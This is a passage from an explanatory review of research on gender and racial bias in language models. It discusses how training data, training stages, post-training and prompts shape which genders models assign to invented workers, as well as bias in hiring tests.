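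The same team tested whether toxic text contributes to bias. Two classifiers flagged about 3.4% of the sentences in the corpus as toxic or hateful. Deleting them reduced bias significantly and slightly lowered performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance equally but did not reduce bias as much. When a large language model instead rewrote the toxic sentences politely, bias fell surprisingly little.

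Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model may have added its own biases. The rewriting may also have preserved the stereotypes, because the model was told to keep each sentence's meaning. If so, a filter that removes only rude wording would leave much of the harmful content in place, as Dodge and colleagues feared about C4's word list.

Results from such small models may not carry over to large ones. To check, Trhlik and colleagues applied several existing methods for reducing bias to BERT and to the BabyLM, and found a correlation of 0.98 between the resulting changes in bias and performance in the two models. This probably overstates the similarity, because the calculation combines the two kinds of change in whatever proportions give the highest correlation, and the study compared few methods. The similarity also may not extend to chatbots, which learn to continue a text, whereas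 BERT and this BabyLM learn mainly by filling in missing words. The researchers recommend using BabyLMs to find promising methods and then confirming the results on larger models.

Reversing gender changes both how many women a corpus mentions and what it portrays them as doing. Because these experiments changed both at once, they cannot show whether a shortage of women or a stereotyped portrayal matters more. They also do not test whether the small share of women among Wikipedia's biographies affects a model. Testing that would require adding or removing whole biographies of women, keeping the mix of occupations the same, and retraining. The effect might be too small to detect in a modern corpus, since all of Wikipedia's biographies make up only about 0.03% of the text.

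### When bias appears during training

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints released by other developers, including OLMo 2 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They did not alter any text themselves. The table gives the percentage of CrowS-Pairs items in which the smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, preferred the stereotyped sentence early in training.

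| Training step | All pairs | Gender | Race | Religion | Sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 20.7 | 26.9 |
| 5,000 | 54.0 | 61.6 | 53.5 | 40.5 | 40.9 |
| 10,000 | 55.9 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 35.1 | 43.0 |
| 20,000 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 57.1 | 41.4 | 38.7 |

Pretraining lasted 1.9 million steps, so most of this change happened in the first 1%. Yahia and colleagues report the sharpest rise in the first 7% of pretraining and fairly stable overall scores after that.

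The untrained model in the first row preferred the stereotyped sentence in 57% of the pairs about gender and 21% of those about religion, although a score of 50% is supposed to mean no preference. These figures must come from features of the sentences, such as their length, combined with the model's random starting values. The change from the first row is therefore more informative than the distance from 50%. Measured this way, bias about religion grew a great deal even though the score stayed below 50%, while the gender score rose by only about 6.5 points. With 320 pairs about gender, a difference of that size could be partly due to chance.

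To connect the scores with the text, Yahia and colleagues measured how strong the stereotype in each test item was in the model's own corpus. For a sentence that calls Italians either "lazy" or "diligent", they took the PMI between "Italy" and "lazy" and subtracted the PMI between "Italy" and "diligent". Two words counted as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other. The researchers checked whether items with a stronger stereotype in the corpus also produced a stronger preference in the model, after controlling for word frequency and sentence length.

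The correlation was absent before training. From step 2,000 onward, when each model had been trained on only about four billion tokens, it was positive and statistically significant on both tests for OLMo 2 and for a Pythia model trained on different text. The correlation held for most types of bias when the researchers examined them separately, and it stayed fairly stable through the rest of training.

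The researchers also found that bias scores and language ability correlated at 0.80 to 0.96 over the course of training. This is weaker evidence, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, whether or not they are related. Comparing items within a single checkpoint avoids that problem. But that comparison still shows only a correlation, and the researchers did not check whether counts from the other model's corpus would have predicted the preferences equally well.

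Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to reduce bias during pretraining instead of relying on post-training. Biderman and colleagues changed their models' bias with a swap in the last 7% of pretraining, so the early rise in bias does not mean that developers must act early. Bias may level off simply because the proportions in the text stay much the same throughout.

### Random seeds and data recipes

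Models trained on identical text can also end up with different biases. Yahia and colleagues tested ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their random seed, which set their starting values and the order of the text. The models' overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%. On the 72 pairs about physical appearance, the range was 19 points, but that is a difference of only 14 pairs. The seed that scored closest to 50% on one bias test did not do so on the other, so a developer cannot reduce bias just by choosing a good seed.

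They also tested 25 models trained on different text. Each had 1 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, but the developers had used different corpora, left out certain sources or applied different filters. The variation among the seeds roughly indicates how much these models would differ by chance.

| Test | Standard deviation, 10 seeds | Standard deviation, 25 data recipes |
|---|---|---|
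| CrowS-Pairs, all pairs | 1.21 | 1.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 1.31 | 2.76 |
| StereoSet, all items | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| StereoSet, gender | 1.36 | 1.65 |

If chance affects both sets of models equally, it accounts for about half of the variance in the overall scores of the 25 models. For gender, it accounts for less than a quarter on CrowS-Pairs and about two thirds on StereoSet. These estimates are rough because the two sets differ in size and training text. Still, many of the differences between recipes are so small that chance variation in training could explain them.

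Leaving Reddit out of the Dolma corpus brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Yahia and colleagues also mixed Dolma with DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus. The StereoSet scores were 61.0%, 61.8%, 61.4%, 63.5% and 61.9% when DCLM-Baseline made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the mixture. There is no obvious reason why 75% should be the worst proportion, and they tested only one model for each mixture, so some of these mixed results may be due to chance.

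The effects of quality filters also depended on the corpus. The table compares two web corpora before and after further filtering with a classifier for either general or educational quality.

| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon+CC, a mix of web pages | 56.1% | 61.7% |
| Its top 10% by the general classifier | 59.8% | 63.7% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| Its top 10% by the general classifier | 57.3% | 62.9% |
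| Its top 10% by the educational classifier | 55.4% | 60.3% |
| Its top 3% by the educational classifier | 52.0% | 60.0% |

Based on the variation between seeds, the difference between two models trained on the same text would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points on CrowS-Pairs and 1.2 on StereoSet. The general classifier's effect on DCLM-Baseline is therefore within the range expected by chance, and its effect on Falcon+CC is only slightly outside it. The strictest educational filter, however, lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 7.2 points, more than four times the standard deviation, and the milder version lowered it by about half as much. The reductions on StereoSet were small enough to be due to chance.

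Educational text may contain fewer casual generalisations about people, but Yahia and colleagues did not test this explanation. A lower score also does not mean that a filter is fair to everyone. Deas and colleagues found that an educational filter removed almost all African American English from another corpus, and neither of these tests measures how well a model handles that dialect.

### Bias that carries over into post-training

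On both tests, overall scores changed little during post-training. To test whether the underlying associations also stayed the same, Yahia and colleagues compared base models of 1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families with their post-trained versions. They measured how much more probability each model assigned to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. For gender, post-training changed this difference by +8.1% in OLMo 2, +2.2% in Qwen2.5 and −0.4% in Llama 3.2. Only the change in OLMo 2 was clearly larger than chance would explain.

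The researchers then added random noise to the model's internal representation of the word that names the group, which weakened the preference for the stereotyped sentence. Next they restored the original internal activity at one point in the model and measured how much of the preference came back. In both the base model and the post-trained model, activity copied from the other model restored the preference about as well as the model's own activity did. Post-training had evidently kept the base model's way of representing these groups.

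However, the noise removed only about 40% of the gender preference in the OLMo 2 base model. It may not have hidden the word completely, or the model may have assigned a higher probability to some stereotyped words than to their opposites, whichever group the sentence mentioned. In that case, StereoSet counts some preferences as gender stereotypes even though they have little to do with gender.

These scores were stable, whereas Thaler and colleagues found that post-training greatly increased the share of women in an earlier OLMo model's text. Both results could hold because the studies measured different behaviour. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of sentences people had already written, while Thaler and colleagues counted the characters a model invented. A model could learn to write about more women and still assign "nurse" a higher probability than "engineer" in a sentence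 about a woman.

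## Chat models that write about more women than the workforce contains

The workers that many chat models invent include a higher share of women than the real workforce, even though most workers in the models' pretraining text are men. At least part of this shift toward women happens in post-training. The clearest evidence comes from OLMo 3, because the Allen Institute for AI released a copy of the model after each stage of training, along with the data.

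### Four versions of OLMo 3

Gadhia and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter base model and the same model after each of three further training stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on tasks with checkable answers.

The four versions of the model each wrote stories of up to 300 words about a worker. The prompt gave the worker's occupation, stated whether they had attended university, and left the model to fill in details such as name, gender and ethnicity. Each version wrote 20 stories for every combination of 15 occupations, two levels of education and four randomness settings, making 9,600 stories across the four versions. Another language model then labelled each worker as male, female or neither. On a separate set of 9,600 stories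 whose prompts had stated the gender, it gave the right label for 90.5% and the opposite gender for 5.5%.

Gadhia and colleagues compared the results with US employment statistics for 2025. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, women made up a larger share of the people OLMo 3 wrote about than of the actual workforce, and the gap widened at each stage. Some of the comparisons are loose. For example, the closest official category to "entrepreneur" was a group of managers not classified elsewhere.

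### Odds ratios and the order of occupations

Gadhia and colleagues report the changes as odds ratios. The odds that a story is about a woman are the number of stories about women divided by the number about men, so 20 women and 80 men give odds of 0.25. Multiplying these odds by an odds ratio of 3.14 gives 0.785, or 44 women and 56 men. The same ratio would raise 50 women in 100 stories to 76, but 2 women only to 6.

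| Version | Odds of a woman, relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval | Women per 100 stories if the base model wrote about 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | – | 50 |
| After SFT | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70 |
| After DPO | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73 |
| After RLVR | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76 |

The largest increase came with SFT. The later increases are less certain, because the three intervals overlap widely and Gadhia and colleagues do not report a direct test between the post-trained versions.

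Occupation mattered far more than the stage of training. The next table gives each occupation's odds relative to those for an artist. The last column converts each ratio into the share of women that would result if 80% of the artists were women.

| Occupation | Odds of a woman, relative to artist | Women, if 80% of artists are women |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary | 8.21 | 97% |
| Nurse | 7.40 | 97% |
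| Teacher | 2.29 | 90% |
| Doctor | 1.10 | 81% |
| Gardener | 0.89 | 78% |
| Scientist | 0.84 | 77% |
| Professor | 0.63 | 72% |
| Author | 0.42 | 63% |
| Chef | 0.38 | 60% |
| Engineer | 0.23 | 48% |
| Entrepreneur | 0.19 | 43% |
| Programmer | 0.14 | 36% |
| Mechanic | 0.016 | 6% |
| Carpenter | 0.006 | 2% |

The occupations fall in a mostly familiar order, with secretaries and nurses at one end and mechanics and carpenters at the other. The statistical model behind the table can't show whether post-training changed this order, because it assigns each occupation a single ratio for all four versions. But in the separate results for each version, each was still least likely to write about women in the male-dominated occupations. Tests of more than 780 checkpoints similarly found that post-training barely changed how strongly models preferred stereotyped sentences.

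The chat model wrote about more women, but not in the same way as it wrote about men. When the prompt stated the worker's gender, the base model's stories about women varied slightly more in content than its stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Post-training made the stories about men much more varied but had little effect on those about women. After the last stage, the stories about men varied more, by about 0.49 standard deviations. This reversal did not appear when the model chose the gender itself.

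### Gender in the tuning data

Dolci Instruct SFT, the dataset used for SFT, has about 2.1 million examples. Gadhia and colleagues counted 2,412,130 female words in it, such as "she" and "mother", and 2,239,724 male ones. That is 7.7% more female words than male ones, so female words make up 52% of the total. Copying that proportion could not push women's share far above half. Most of the examples that mention the 15 occupations, however, associate the worker with men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither count explains the increase.

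The explanation could still be in data the researchers didn't count. They identified each worker's gender from the users' requests alone, whereas fine-tuning normally trains a model to write the answers. If a user asked for a story about an engineer and the answer introduced an engineer named Maria, the count would miss her.

Ettinger and colleagues explain that they started training the SFT version from a model that had already learned from a different set of examples, many with long written-out reasoning, rather than from the base model. The increase between the base model and the SFT version therefore reflects two datasets, and Gadhia and colleagues examined only one of them.

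A total for the whole dataset can also hide a large skew in the few examples that resemble the test. Suppose 15,000 examples are stories, each with 15 gendered words, and four fifths of those words are female. The stories would make up only 0.7% of the dataset but supply 135,000 of the 172,000 surplus female words. A model could learn from them to write stories about women even if the rest of the data were almost balanced.

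### Two base models with opposite skews

Post-training cannot be the whole explanation, because the base version of OLMo 3 already favoured women. In contrast, the base version of OLMo 7B, which Thaler and colleagues tested, underrepresented women in most occupations. The two models are about the same size and come from the same institute, but the studies differ in at least three ways.

One difference is the training text. OLMo 7B was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens of the Dolma corpus, while OLMo 3 was trained on a newer and larger corpus, Dolma 3. Ettinger and colleagues also deliberately included instructions with answers, and examples of step-by-step reasoning, in the 100 billion tokens used after OLMo 3's main pretraining. The "base" model had therefore already been trained on the kind of text used in post-training. Gadhia and colleagues did not count occupations in Dolma 3, so it is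 unknown whether women appear in it more often than in Dolma.

The prompts also differed. OLMo 7B continued short openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber". OLMo 3 received a paragraph introducing a personal narrative about someone's background, hopes and struggles, and had to fill in details including the person's gender. Such a paragraph resembles a request to a chatbot, so a base model trained on many chatbot answers may continue it in their style.

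The third difference is the method of measurement. Thaler and colleagues discarded texts that contained both male and female words, which may have removed more texts about women than about men. Gadhia and colleagues' classifier would keep a life story about a woman carpenter who learned the trade from her father, and label the carpenter female.

Giving OLMo 7B the prompts written for OLMo 3, and classifying its stories in the same way, would show how much of the conflict between the two studies comes from the models themselves. Without that test, the studies do not establish that pretraining text has become more favourable to women.

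### Details that sway a model's guess

The wording of a prompt can change the gender a model assigns to a person, even when it says nothing about that person. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) collected 124 concepts with a gender stereotype, such as a cosmetics store or a hardware store. They wrote sentences in which someone either used the thing ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store") or only came across it ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"), then asked nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, for the person's likely gender.

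After a neutral sentence about someone walking down the street, 14.2% of the answers were female. When the person merely came across something associated with women, the figure rose to 34.8%. Across all the concepts, whether associated with men or women, coming across something had 73% as large an effect as using it.

The researchers also measured the probabilities of male and female words directly in four base models. A gender-stereotyped concept nearly doubled the odds of the matching gender when it was only part of the scene, and multiplied them by about 2.2 when the person used it. Neutral concepts tended to shift the odds slightly towards women, so the comparison sentences were not perfectly matched.

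Since these four models had no post-training, the association must come from pretraining. It also resembles co-occurrence more than reasoning about a person, because walking past a shop reveals almost nothing about someone's gender. In the OLMo 3 stories, stating that the worker had attended university doubled the odds that the worker was a woman, about as large an effect as SFT. The percentage of women from one prompt is therefore a poor summary of a model.

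### Stories from other chat models

Chat models other than OLMo also write about too many women. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten chat models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write the opening of a story whose main character had a given occupation. They also asked for the character's full name and used a program to infer gender from the name. The program was right for 98.8% of a sample of 3,000 stories. Each model wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations.

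Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in only five. Women's share of the characters in an occupation exceeded their share of its US workforce by an average of 14 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. Lawyers and emergency medical workers were among the mostly male occupations that the models portrayed as mostly female.

The researchers then ranked the occupations by the share of men and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.34 to 0.66 with employment statistics and 0.46 to 0.74 with a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each occupation seemed. All ten models matched the people's ratings more closely than the employment statistics, although for GPT-4o the difference was only 0.03. Part of the difference may come from the employment data, which combine some occupations, such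 as writers and authors, that people had rated separately.

An earlier test also found that models' choices matched people's perceptions of occupations more closely than employment statistics. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave four models sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers. The models were three to six times as likely to choose the occupation that matched the stereotype for that pronoun. Because the pronoun fixed the gender and the model chose only the occupation, a general tendency to create female characters would not have affected the result.

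Post-training does not always make models write about more women. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025) asked eight chat models in German to describe a person, without naming an occupation or any stereotyped trait.

| Model | Women among the people described |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% |
| Euro | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% |
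| Uncensored | 38% |
| Sauerkraut | 29% |
| Occiglot | 29% |
| Mistral Nemo | 28% |

All eight models had been through post-training, yet half wrote mostly about men. When the prompts did include a stereotyped job, hobby or trait, every model matched the stereotype more often than not, whichever gender it favoured overall. German grammar complicates the comparison because the word for "person" is feminine, the word for "human being" is masculine, and the gender of the people described tended to match the noun in the prompt.

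### Film scripts, animals and children's stories

Newer commercial models can still favour men in some kinds of writing. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on 22 occupations and household tasks. They first asked the models who usually performs each role in the United States, India, Kenya or Nigeria, then asked for material for films, videos, podcasts and images about a person in that role, without mentioning gender.

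Across five general-purpose models, the answers to the direct questions corresponded to an average of 44% men, while the scripts and other material corresponded to 66%. For cooks, the share of men rose from 16% to 79%. The shift was largest in Hindi and Yoruba, while English prompts about India, Kenya and Nigeria produced only small shifts that could be due to chance. A test in English alone would therefore miss much of the male skew.

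Kazemi and colleagues attribute the conflict with the story study to differences in the prompts' roles, nationalities and languages, and in how the studies identified gender. Genre may also matter. They cite research that found about three men for every woman in film and television, so a request for a film script may draw on text with more men than a request for the opening of a story would. They did not count characters in any training corpus to test this.

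The excess of women also does not extend to animals. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) examined about 23,800 stories with animal characters from six models, most of which avoided gender or used "it". GPT-5.1 made the main animal male in 65.2% of its stories, compared with 39.8% in similar stories completed by people. Only 3.8% of Claude's animals were female.

Stereotypes can also persist when a prompt specifies the gender. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) analysed 62,711 children's stories that models wrote for a son or a daughter. The stories for sons had a 16.3% higher ratio of words about agency, such as achieving and leading, to words about communion, such as caring and sharing. The ratio was higher for sons in all 15 models with enough data.

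### Hiring tests that favour women

In a hiring test, researchers give a model identical applications under male and female names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used 48,048 pairs of applications for real US job advertisements. Thirteen models answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the 12 later models favoured women, by between 0.18 points (Gemma 4 31B) and 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap. Even for GPT-3.5-turbo, about 95% of the pairs received the same decision, so these gaps are much smaller than those in the stories.

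The results for race showed a similar reversal. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured names associated with White people, and each later model either favoured names associated with Black people or showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused both reversals. That is plausible, but GPT-3.5-turbo had also been through post-training, it was the only model from 2023, and the study included no base models.

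Most other tests also find a tilt toward women. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man. This is a relative difference, so if they hired half of the men, they would hire about 57% of the women. The gap was larger for hiring decisions than for ratings of the same applicants' qualifications.

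*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a test by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions. By contrast, another study it describes found that ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements when it assessed applicants. A preference for women in hiring may have a different cause from an excess of women in stories, because in hiring the model judges a person whose gender it has been given.

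### Possible causes

Chen, Zhan and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they tried to reduce a male default. As evidence, they compare the newer models with GPT-2 XL, which made 82% of its main characters men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from those models in size, age and pretraining text. The OLMo 3 comparison is much stronger evidence that post-training raises women's share, because all four versions have the same base model.

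That comparison does not show that anyone intended the change. Ettinger and colleagues list fine-tuning sources for chat, mathematics, coding, safety and science, among other subjects, but they do not describe any of them as meant to balance the gender of characters. The safety examples might still have had some balancing effect.

When Kazemi and colleagues told models to include balanced representation or not to default to a male protagonist, seven of the eight models wrote about too many women. The instruction about balance lowered the correlation between GPT-5.1's choices and local people's views of who performs each role from 0.45 to −0.22. A model writes one story at a time, so if it avoids a male protagonist in every story, the whole collection is about women. Training that rewards avoiding male protagonists could cause the same overcorrection.

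Training on text written by other models is another likely cause. For OLMo 3's fine-tuning, Ettinger and colleagues replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 favours female characters, as GPT-4o does, OLMo 3 could have learned to do the same from those answers. This would help explain why models from different developers share the skew, though not how it first arose.

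The content of tuning data can affect how often a model writes about women. UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model, was the only model in Kazemi and colleagues' study that shifted towards women when it wrote scripts. Its developers had tuned it on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers. A Nigerian model with the same architecture but different tuning data shifted strongly towards men.

Preference data could raise the share of women in a model's writing even if most of the people in the data are men. DPO makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one, so its effect depends on how the two differ. Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words in OLMo 7B's tuning data. In the example answers, 61% of these words were male. In the preference data, the average imbalance towards men was 12.8% among the preferred answers and 20.4% among the rejected ones. Training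 on these pairs would therefore favour women slightly, and the model trained on them did overrepresent women in most occupations.

On the logarithmic scale that the statistical model uses, 73% of the increase in OLMo 3 happened by the end of SFT, before the model saw any preference pairs. The example answers used in SFT are therefore more likely than the preference data to be the main cause. DPO could also have contributed, because many of the preferred answers came from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a much smaller version. If the large model writes about more women than the small one, DPO would teach OLMo 3 to write about more women too, even though nobody had judged the answers by gender.

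Post-training might also exaggerate a majority that the base model already had. This would fit the finding that women's share rose further above the workforce share except in the most male-dominated occupations. Lower randomness also increased the odds of a woman, as expected where women were already the more likely choice. However, post-training made OLMo 3 less certain of its next word on average, whereas a general sharpening of probabilities would have made it more certain. The average covers every word in a story, so the model could still have become more certain when choosing a name or the first pronoun.

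Researchers could test the influence of the example answers directly by fine-tuning the same base model twice, once on the original answers and once on a copy with the genders of invented characters swapped. If the example answers are the main cause, the model trained on the swapped copy should write about fewer women.
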